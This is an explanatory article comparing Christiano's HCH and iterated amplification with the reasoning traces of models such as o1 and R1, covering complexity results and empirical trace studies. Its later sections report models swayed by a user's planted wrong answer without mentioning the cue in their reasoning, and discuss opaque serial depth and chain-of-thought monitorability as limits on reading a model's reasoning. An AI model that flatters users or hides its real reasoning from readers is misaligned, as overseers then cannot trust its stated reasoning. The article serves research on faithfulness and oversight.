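# HCH trees of short-lived reasoners compared with single-model chain-of-thought reasoning

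## What are HCH, iterated amplification and a reasoning trace?

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), defined it in 2016. Nobody can build HCH, since the tree of copies has no end. Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano also proposed, aims to produce an AI system whose answers approach those of such a tree.

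Reasoning models, which have a different origin, are language models that companies train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, mainly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). Early examples are OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Descriptions of reasoning models and HCH can sound very similar, though the similarity may be only in the wording. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learns to break tricky steps into simpler ones, and the people in an HCH tree likewise break hard questions into simpler ones.

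### Hugh and his machine

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of a text from 29 January 2016, defines HCH by describing Hugh, a man with a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So when Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can use the machine to consult another copy, and so on.

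Let H(Q, M) be Hugh's answer to question Q when he can consult machine M. HCH is a machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Nothing in that equation makes the consulting stop. In the comments on the post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion bottoms out, given that every copy is the same man and should do the same thing. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's habits. If Hugh hands every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of copies, none of whom does any work. (The equation then becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which is true of any machine.) If he instead answers what he can and splits up only what he cannot, the questions get smaller until a copy can answer one unaided, and the copies pass their answers back up. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. The first Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks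 for each separately. The copy working on A finds that it needs three smaller lemmas, one of which is easy. Copies in different branches do not talk to each other, so the tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Whether the questions shrink also affects whether the equation that defines HCH has only one solution. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that it may have odd ones. For example, a machine might answer every question with the same text, which is so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. If Hugh always consults this machine before he answers, the machine also satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions need not end, specifying the person does not determine what HCH is, and someone has to rule out the bad solutions.

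Christiano wanted HCH to be a precise stand-in for "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with far more thought than one life allows. The question "What would Hugh think on ideal reflection?" is too vague to use as a training target. HCH at least has an exact specification, and Christiano called it the best one available for the time being, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems.

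The post also lists versions that somebody could in principle run. One replaces the perfect imitation with an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Another uses a reinforcement learner, which searches for the answer that the person, again with the system's help, would rate most highly. A third uses a prediction market. None of these can be more capable than the predictor, the learner or the traders inside it. Christiano hoped that they would be no less capable either, and would still reflect the person's judgment, but he saw a tension between these goals. A more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests.

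A later comment on the post, by Rafael Harth, clarifies the definition by describing HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the person h and the time t that each copy has to think. Time spent waiting for an answer doesn't count toward t, so a deep tree uses none of the thinking time of the copies above it. Kennaway also objects that consulting copies of himself can only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. That objection is fair if each copy has unlimited time, but not if each has an hour, because the tree can then do work that no single copy has time for.

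In the same thread, cousin_it proposed a finite tree with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and asks ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could pass around references to stored material, but added that most people were less optimistic.

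### Subcalls, and two strengths of HCH

Ought, a non-profit that set out to test these ideas with real people, offers a more everyday version. Its *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to think of the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, and then to imagine delegating up to 100 tasks in that time to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that its answer appears immediately. If each copy delegates to 100 copies of its own, the total is 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work, while 15 minutes pass for the person at the top.

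Factored cognition is the idea that sophisticated thinking can be broken into many small, mostly independent tasks. Each task is delegated through a subcall, a term from programming, in which a fresh reasoner sees only the question it is given and returns only an answer. HCH takes this idea to its limit. Ought treated it as an experimental question whether important kinds of thinking can be broken down this way.

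In the 2016 definition, every consultation is one question and one answer, after which the copy is gone. This is now called weak HCH, because Christiano later described strong HCH, in which a member can continue a conversation with a copy and pass along references to data or to other copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how this works. A member first creates a copy that has received no messages and gets a pointer to it, say @1. Sending a message to @1 produces a reply and a second pointer, @2, which stands for the copy as it is after that exchange. The member can send a follow-up question to @2, or go back to @1 and ask something else, in which case the copy will know nothing of the first conversation. Pointers to data work similarly. A member who could never read a whole book in 15 minutes can hold a reference to it, open it at one page, or pass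 the reference on without opening the book.

In his later writing, Christiano generally uses "HCH" to mean the strong version, but many readers still take it to mean the weak one. Some accounts of strong HCH also add a shared external memory that every member can read and write. People who disagree about what HCH can remember may therefore be talking about different versions of it.

### Multiplying 351 by 5019

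Ought's standard illustration is the question "What is 351 * 5019?" Each worker in the tree has 15 minutes and a workspace, which is a small table that holds the question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and eventually the worker's reply. One subquestion in Ought's example is "What is 300 * 5019?" There are several ways to complete the tree from there, and the table below shows one.

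| Member | Question it sees | Subquestions it asks | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019, 1 × 5019 | 1,761,669 |
| First helper | 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 |
| Helper's helper | 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |
| Second helper | 50 × 5019 | none | 250,950 |
| Third helper | 1 × 5019 | none | 5,019 |

The first helper has to multiply 300 by 5019 and doesn't know about the number 351. It notices that 300 is 3 followed by two zeros, so it asks a copy for 3 × 5019 and appends two zeros to the answer. The copy that works out 15,057 doesn't know that the zeros will be added. The top member receives three numbers, without any working, and adds them up.

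Such a member sees neither the original question nor the other members' answers. This keeps each job small, and it means that a mistake can reach other members only through an answer. If the first helper misplaces a zero and returns 1,505,070, the top member receives a plausible but wrong number and can't see the step that produced the error. The top member could ask a second copy the same question and compare the answers. In strong HCH, it could also go back to the first helper and ask how it got the number.

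Real trees need a stopping rule as well as workers with good habits, and Ought uses a budget. Whoever poses the question sets the total number of calls to workers. Each worker decides how much of the remaining budget a subquestion may use, and gets back any calls it doesn't use. The tree above needs five calls: one for the top member, two for the first helper and its subcall, and one for each of the other two helpers. Ought describes HCH as this scheme with an unlimited budget.

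The example favors the method because there is a well-known way to split a product into independent parts. It is less obvious how to divide a question like which of two job offers to accept.

### The amplification loop

An HCH tree of a billion people would be impractical as a product, so iterated amplification is a proposal for getting the tree's answers without running it.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks where it is hard to tell good output from bad, which training a model requires. A program can do this for a game of Go, and a person can do it for labelling photographs, but neither can do it for some other tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of managing the security of a large computer network. No one can judge the whole job, but a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers,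 attacks on the routers, and ways in which the two might interact. A person can also judge the smallest parts, such as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. If people can do both, they can combine training signals for the parts into one for the whole task.

Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. In the first, amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) writes this combined system as Amplify^H(X), where H is the person and X is the model. H thinks of a useful subquestion, X answers it, H thinks of the next, and after a fixed number of subquestions H composes the final answer. In the second step, distillation, a model learns to give that final answer directly, without the person or the subquestions. The improved model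 then replaces the old one, and the two steps repeat.

In the multiplication example, X starts by answering at random, so H ignores it and answers only what a person can do alone, such as 3 × 5019. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer 300 × 5019 by asking X for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros, and X learns to give 1,505,700 directly. In the next round, H answers 351 × 5019 by asking X for three products and adding them. No one ever runs a tree more than one level deep. H and the copies of X together are always slightly better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them.

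A comment below Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a plain summary of the scheme, shows how fast the imitated team grows. If the person uses two copies of the model in each round, the first model knows nothing, and every distillation is perfect, then after n rounds the model imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third and 1,023 after the tenth, although each round uses only one person and two copies of the model. With no limit on the number of rounds, the imitated team becomes the HCH tree.

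Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network many times to look ahead and pick better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict what the search will pick. Unlike Go, whose rules determine the winner, amplification has no external standard for a good answer, only the one implicit in how the person asks for subanswers and combines them. Cotra's summary therefore sets two conditions: neither step may introduce aims the person doesn't have, and at least some people must be able to keep getting better results by delegating more, without limit. Christiano and his co-authors tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person.

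### What a reasoning model does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it can read at a given moment, including the user's question, any instructions, and what the model has written so far. The model produces all its text one token at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass, a single calculation through a fixed stack of layers that gives a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one of these tokens, appends it to the context, and starts another forward pass.

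A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains this with a simple picture in which each layer takes input only from the layer beneath it, so in a model with L layers information can move through at most L stages before the token comes out. Writing more tokens raises the limit, because over T tokens the input goes through T passes in sequence, and the tokens in between carry results from one pass to the next. With enough tokens, a model can solve problems that no single pass can. Attention, the part of the mechanism that looks back over the text, gives each pass access to every earlier token in the context, as *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) notes in discussing why chains of thought help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the written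 text as a form of working memory.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. The text of that work is its reasoning trace. The model writes the trace one token at a time in a single context, and for each new token it can draw on the question and everything already in the trace.

To multiply 351 by 5019, such a model might write that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700 and 50 × 5019 is 250,950, then add the two products and another 5,019. It might then check the total by computing 351 × 5000 plus 351 × 19. These steps are much the same as those in Ought's tree, but while the model works out 50 × 5019, its context also contains the original question, the earlier product and any false starts.

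DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints part of a real trace by an early version of R1-Zero, the experimental model in that work. The problem concerns the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation in x. It then writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation, which is still in its context. Nobody had shown it how to do this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, plus a second score for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. During training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, under a limit of 32,768 that DeepSeek later doubled, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

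OpenAI had reported a similar jump four months earlier. Its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the same competition, while o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each problem. OpenAI hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary. DeepSeek released its models to the public, so anyone who ran R1 could read the whole trace.

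Both are now historical. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Irish Examiner, *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*). As of late 2026, the leading models routinely reason at length and often work as agents, alone or in teams.

### Five assumptions

Five features of reasoning in HCH can be compared with a reasoning trace. Two of them, separate subcalls and the lack of lasting memory, follow directly from the 2016 definition, in which the machine's reply depends only on the question. (Hugh does remember what he has asked so far within a single consultation.) The definition sets no limit on the length of a question or an answer, so a third feature, small messages, appears only when somebody gives each member little time to read or deliberately restricts message bandwidth, the amount of information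 that one reasoner can pass to the next.

The members of an HCH tree are people, so they write their messages to each other in language that people can read. The definition makes only these messages visible, not what Hugh thinks during his hour. The term "translucence" is adapted from Fabien Roger's 2023 "Translucent Thoughts" hypotheses and is not part of HCH. It describes a system that does its hard thinking in text that people can at least partly read.

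In HCH itself, a person takes every step, and Christiano's hopes for it rest on that person being prudent and wise. When a trained model replaces the person, training has to ensure that the model takes steps a person would endorse.

| Assumption | What it says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subcalls | A fresh reasoner answers each subquestion and sees only that subquestion | The 2016 definition; factored cognition adds that the tasks are small |
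| No lasting memory | A reasoner keeps nothing from one consultation to the next | The 2016 definition; strong HCH relaxes it |
| Small messages | Little information passes between reasoners | Only variants with short working times or restricted messages; pointers relax it |
| Readable reasoning | People can follow the text in which the work happens | Implicit in the 2016 definition, for messages only; "translucence" is a later word |
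| Steps a person would endorse | Each step is one that a sensible person would take or approve | True by construction in the 2016 definition; a goal of training in iterated amplification |

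## Is a long trace a chain, a tree or something between?

A reasoning trace is a single sequence of tokens, but a model can use it to write out a branching argument line by line. The work in an HCH tree can also be partly sequential despite the tree's branches, because its members may have to wait for one another.

### Notes for a successor or questions for a helper

Ought describes two ways to get more than 15 minutes of thought out of workers who have only 15 minutes each. Call the worker H, the task x and the number of calls n. In the scheme that Ought calls iteration, the workers follow one another:

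f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, the number of calls remaining (2) and an empty note. After 15 minutes, this worker hands a partial answer to a second, who also sees the task, improves the answer and passes it to a third. The third worker sees that no calls remain and gives the final answer. Each worker passes on only notes to the next, and these must be short enough to read in the time available.

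The other scheme is recursion:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

Here one worker keeps the task and can call helpers, who can call helpers of their own, up to n calls in total. If the number of calls is unlimited, this is HCH.

A trace looks much more like iteration. Each forward pass is like a worker with a small, fixed amount of time, and the token it writes is like a note to the next worker. But a worker in Ought's chain can rewrite the notes, whereas a forward pass can only add one token at the end. Ought's workers also know how many calls remain, while a model usually doesn't have that count.

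The largest difference is that a forward pass can use attention to look back at the internal results of earlier passes as well as at the text, as if a worker could read some of its predecessor's thoughts. However, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that only the written token carries information from the later layers of one pass back to the first layers of the next, so the successor can see half-finished work directly but has to start over from the conclusion as written.

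A single trace can also be recursive. A model that multiplies 351 by 5019 in writing can work through Ought's tree one branch at a time, as a computer runs a recursive program on one processor. The program normally discards a subroutine's intermediate work once it has the result, but the trace keeps it.

Trees of real people contain chains, too. A person who waits for a helper gets extra time to think, which breaks the 15-minute rule. To prevent this, Ought prefers to replace the person at every subcall. One worker handles everything up to the first question, and another takes over the workspace when the answer arrives. Each member of the tree then becomes a short chain of workers who leave notes for each other.

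### Ten levels, ten questions, one day each

Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity. The tree has 1,111,111,111 members, who each do one day of work. How long the answer takes depends on whether people ask their ten questions together, so that members can work in parallel, or one after another.

Let T(k) be the waiting time in days for a tree with k levels, so T(1) = 1. If each person asks questions in b batches and reads the answers to one batch before writing the next, then T(k) = 1 + b × T(k − 1).

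| How each person asks ten questions | Waiting time for ten levels |
|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days |
| Two batches of five | 1,023 days, or 2.8 years |
| Five batches of two | 2,441,406 days, or about 6,700 years |
| One at a time | 1,111,111,111 days, or about 3 million years |

The amount of work is the same in every row. The person at the top also has the same experience in each, because in HCH no time passes for a person while a copy is answering. The definition doesn't require the questions to be asked simultaneously, and in the standard account of amplification, the person thinks of each subquestion after reading the previous answer.

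Learning physics from scratch seems to need the slower rows, since a person who doesn't yet know what a derivative is can hardly ask a sensible question about a differential equation. The commenter cousin_it doubted the guess for a related reason, arguing that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at each level. Christiano did not reply in the thread. In a tree like this nobody becomes fluent, because every copy starts fresh. Anything learned has to be in the messages or in stored material they point to.

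### The depth of a trace

The forward passes in a trace can't be batched, because each one has to wait for the token before it. A 60-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek first set for R1-Zero, can run a calculation through 60 × 32,768 layers in sequence, or nearly two million.

A layer is a loose unit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, where each operation takes at most two numbers as input. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Multiplying a thousand separate pairs has a depth of one. The team calculated that a single forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662. Doubling the context length adds only 20 to that figure, whereas each further token the model generates adds another pass.

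Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000 per pass. Depth per pass has grown slowly over the years, and developers have added depth mainly by having models write more.

There is no way to convert a person's day into forward passes, so these totals are little help in judging whether a tree or a trace does more work. Their shapes are easier to compare. A tree whose members ask all their questions at once is a billion people wide and ten days deep. A trace is narrow and deep, and its parallel work happens inside each forward pass. Its depth is only an upper limit on how much sequential reasoning it contains, because a model can write thousands of tokens that make no difference to what comes later.

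### What ideal chains and trees could solve

Complexity theory compares such schemes without a common unit. It sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the input length n. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve with a fixed depth for inputs of any length. Finding out whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets is probably not in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers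 with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little from a trace if the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length n. With about n² tokens it can solve the one-way-street problem, and with polynomially many it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Their proof treats the trace as a pure chain. Each token stands for one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and rewrites a tape one cell at a time, and each forward pass uses the earlier tokens to compute what is now on the tape. Traces of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P, because running a transformer polynomially many times takes only polynomial time.

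The construction relies on features that real models don't quite have. Attention must spread evenly over the tokens it selects and ignore all others, and a position may not attend to itself. One normalisation step differs slightly from the usual one, and numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the total length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomially many passes through a large model likely to be intractable in practice.

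The comparable results for human oversight began with *AI safety via debate* (2018), where Geoffrey Irving and colleagues studied a game in which two AI models argue and a human picks the winner. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed perfect play. A judge who reads a single argument can then settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Polynomially many rounds are enough for PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge only needs to look at a number of bits proportional to log n.

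In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the method to HCH. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that amplification with weak HCH also reaches PSPACE, but the tree in the proof never branches. The first member sets up a Turing machine and passes its state and whole tape to a copy. That copy carries out one step and passes the result to another copy, and so on until the machine stops and the copies pass the answer back up. This procedure is Ought's iteration written as recursion, and the chain may be exponentially long.

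Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, uses a tree that branches. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The computation may fill a tape that is too long for any message, so no member sees the tape. A member gets a question such as "What state was the machine in at step i, and what symbol was it reading?" and asks copies three things about step i − 1: the state and symbol, the symbol one cell to the left, and the symbol one cell to the right. The questions stay short because even a step number in the billions has only ten digits.

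The drawback is that the copies answer the same questions again and again, because every question leads to at least two more about the step before. The tree that proves one lemma thousands of times has the same problem. Ought notes that a system could store each answer and reuse it. A trace can reuse earlier results without a separate store, because they stay in the context.

In Hubinger's first post, HCH with pointers (strong HCH) can solve every problem in R, the class of problems that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory. A trace of unlimited length can also solve these problems, since it can simulate any Turing machine.

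| Class | Problems it contains | Ideal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Solvable by a circuit of fixed depth | Transformers without a trace stay inside this class |
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Traces of polynomial length, exactly |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate with perfect play |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH |
| R | Solvable by a computer at all | Strong HCH, and traces of unlimited length |

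Trees look stronger than traces in this table mostly because the proofs count different things. Merrill and Sabharwal count every token in the trace. Hubinger counts only the human's own work and not the consultations, so an exponentially long chain of copies counts the same as a single call. If the trace's length weren't counted either, an exponentially long trace could solve everything in EXP.

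Hubinger also assumes that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and that training produces an optimal model. One commenter pointed out that people can solve small cases of logic problems thought to lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the computation a problem needs grows as inputs grow without limit, while a real person or model has a fixed amount of computation for a problem of a particular size.

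Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal system in these proofs, and safety arguments about it don't cover the systems people do build. The first commenter replied that a guarantee about the optimum is still useful, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions. That seems fair, but it is a modest use for the theorems. Irving and colleagues called their own results "analogies only", and none of this can predict whether a tree of a thousand people would beat R1 on a given physics problem.

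### What researchers find in traces

A trace could in theory have almost any structure, so it helps to read some. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied R1's traces by hand. They then had GPT-4o label 400 traces, drawn equally from four kinds of task, and inspected the labels. R1 tends to follow a fixed order. It restates the problem, then splits it into parts and works through them to an interim answer. This is usually the longest stretch of the trace. R1 then goes through rounds of reconsideration, many of which begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before giving a final answer. It rarely makes a plan first and instead breaks up the problem as it goes.

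One of the problems is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat, got 240, and began to express doubt about which answer was right. In the thirteenth round it fixed a seat again and got the same 240, and in the twentieth it tried another variant and got 480. Marjanović and colleagues call this kind of return to earlier ideas "rumination". They found more verbatim repetition on harder mathematics problems.

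They compare the rounds to self-consistency sampling, in which a model answers the same question several times separately and the most common answer is chosen. A tree could do that by asking several copies the same question. But R1's rounds are not separate, since both 720 and 240 were already in the context by the thirteenth.

It is unclear whether other models' traces generally have this structure. Traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 looked much the same, but those from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss looked very different. DeepSeek also filtered some of R1's training data and had people correct part of it, which may explain some of R1's habits.

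Other researchers draw a trace as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. In *ReasoningFlow* (2025), for instance, many later steps can use the same result, whereas in an HCH tree an answer goes only to the copy that asked for it. The graphs of real traces in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) were mostly straight lines with an occasional branch, and steps that combine several branches were relatively rare. This counts against describing a trace as an HCH tree, since the upper members of an HCH tree mostly combine answers.

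A trace's text may not show all of its structure. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) recovered properties of the graph of reasoning steps from a model's internal activations, most clearly in the middle layers. The same graph could produce several different texts, depending on the order in which the model writes the steps.

Setting subgoals is the habit closest to delegation. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how training affects it, using the number puzzle Countdown. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach the target 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They taught small models to check results, backtrack from dead ends, set subgoals and work backward from the target. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backward. Subgoal setting survived when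 the teaching examples combined it with backtracking alone.

In a control experiment, the teaching examples had the same length but contained only placeholder tokens. The small Llama model then did no better than without teaching, at roughly 30 to 35%, so length alone did not help. But a puzzle with four numbers gives a model little reason to delegate, and subgoals might work better on problems that take days.

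### Questions that a model asks itself

Some traces read like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems, using a language model to judge the traces. After adjusting for length, R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than those of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, to contain a question followed by its answer. For QwQ-32B the difference was about 46 points. Both reasoning models' traces also changed viewpoint more often. In R1's trace for one chemistry problem, the judge identified five "voices", including a sceptical checker.

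Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This suggests the judge can tell speakers apart in a real debate, but it doesn't establish that a reasoning trace contains distinct speakers.

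The conversational style seems to help the model. In a smaller model trained on R1's output, Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Amplifying it raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. They also trained a small model, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Answered questions and clashes between approaches both became more common, but attempts to reconcile the approaches hardly increased. This fits the finding that traces rarely combine their branches.

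When a model asks itself a question in a trace, it answers with everything written so far in its context, including its reason for asking and any answer it already favors. The question is therefore not a subcall. The work behind the answer also stays in context unless the system erases it once finished. A trace is a chain in which a model can write out parts of a tree, but those parts are not isolated from each other as the members of HCH are.

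A trace in which a sceptic argues with an enthusiast in front of the same reader is closer to debate than to HCH. In HCH, every copy of Hugh has the same temperament, and copies in different branches never talk to each other. Using one model for all the voices is consistent with HCH, since its members are all the same person.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. For the comparison with HCH, it matters more whether the answer to a subquestion would change without the rest of the trace. The answer to 50 × 5019 probably wouldn't. The seating problem is less certain, because a fresh copy asked to check the answer 720 would not have seen the 240 that kept recurring in R1's trace.

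## Are the steps of a trace independent of one another?

A fresh copy in an HCH tree would not have seen the 240 that disrupted R1's reasoning in the seating problem. Isolation can also keep out hints and bad arguments.

### What isolation keeps out

Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether a bridge is safe and mentions that the mayor is sure it is. The remark may sway Hugh. But if he asks one copy how much weight the bridge must carry and another how strong its cables are, neither copy hears about the mayor unless Hugh mentions him in the question. Similarly, a misleading argument that one copy comes across can reach Hugh only through that copy's answer, and it can't reach the other copies unless Hugh passes it on.

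Isolation makes it harder for a bias to spread but doesn't prevent it. Hugh can ask a leading question, such as why the cables are strong enough, or ignore an answer he doesn't like. The machine cousin_it imagined, which gives everyone the same irresistible text, would do all its damage through answers.

Isolation also makes it more useful to ask several copies the same question. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong, and Hugh asks three copies. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. If all three work from the same misleading notes and so make the same mistake, the chance is still 30%, and asking three doesn't help. Real copies would fall somewhere between, because isolation removes only the errors that come from a shared context, and the copies are all the same man with the same blind spots.

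The steps of a trace all share one context, so none of them is isolated the way the reasoners in an HCH tree are. We need experiments to find out how much difference this makes.

### Subquestions in one context or in many

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They used a chat model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which predates reasoning models. They gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Two collections contain questions that need several facts, the third covers elementary science, and the fourth covers common misconceptions.

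They compared three ways of prompting the model to reason:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one context and then answers.
- **Subquestions in one context.** The model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next, and so on, all in the same context.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts.** The model lists subquestions, and a fresh context answers each one without seeing the original question. The model then reads the answers and revises its list, for example by writing an answer into a later subquestion that depends on it. When it has enough, it gets the original question again with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses.

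One of the questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Both methods that use subquestions split this into when each band formed and gave the answers 1996 and 2004, so their written reasoning looks the same. But the third method answers each subquestion in a separate context, and the context for dating Paramore doesn't mention that two bands are being compared. This method is an HCH tree with one level of helpers.

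| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing cue (average of two cues) | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

The average in the second row combines two cues with very different effects. One was a pattern in the worked examples, whose correct answer was always A, and it hardly affected any of the three methods. The other was a remark from the user, who named a wrong answer as probably correct and asked what the model thought. With that remark, chain of thought lost 21.3 points, subquestions in one context lost 29.1, and subquestions in separate contexts lost 9.2. The cue never came up in the reasoning that the team checked.

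The user's remark lowered accuracy even more with the question-and-answer format than with ordinary chain of thought. The loss shrank only when the model answered the subquestions in separate contexts. Some loss remained, probably because the model still reads the remark when it chooses the subquestions and again when it combines the answers.

The last two rows test whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning. For the truncation score, the team cut the reasoning off after each step, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the model's answer after the full reasoning. A score of 20.5 means the early answer differed about a fifth of the time, averaged over all the cutoff points. A model whose answer was fixed before it began reasoning would score zero. Again, the format made little difference and isolation nearly doubled the score.

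In the corruption test, the model put a mistake in one step, continued the reasoning from there, and answered. Here the format accounts for most of the rise, from 9.6% to 28.7%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected something like this because a later subquestion often quotes an earlier answer, which makes that answer harder to ignore.

One test plants a mistake in a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. A changed answer counts as a good sign because it means that the stated reasoning matters. But this sensitivity is also a weakness for anyone who wants correct answers, because a wrong subanswer is more likely to spoil the result. A model that notices the planted mistake and works around it gets a low score. *RFEval* (2026), which alters the reasoning of more recent models, describes such "silent corrections" as likely on tasks where the model has to fix any error before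 it can finish.

The post *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* presents this work alongside a companion paper. Both tests come from the companion paper, which found that the same models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and relied on it very little for others. The 2023 comparison used one model and four sets of fairly short questions, so it can't show how much isolation helps in general.

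### A hint inside a reasoning trace

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with reasoning models. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) comes close. It plants a wrong answer in the prompt and compares models with and without a chain of thought, but it has no condition with separate contexts. It concludes that reasoning reduces the bias but also masks it.

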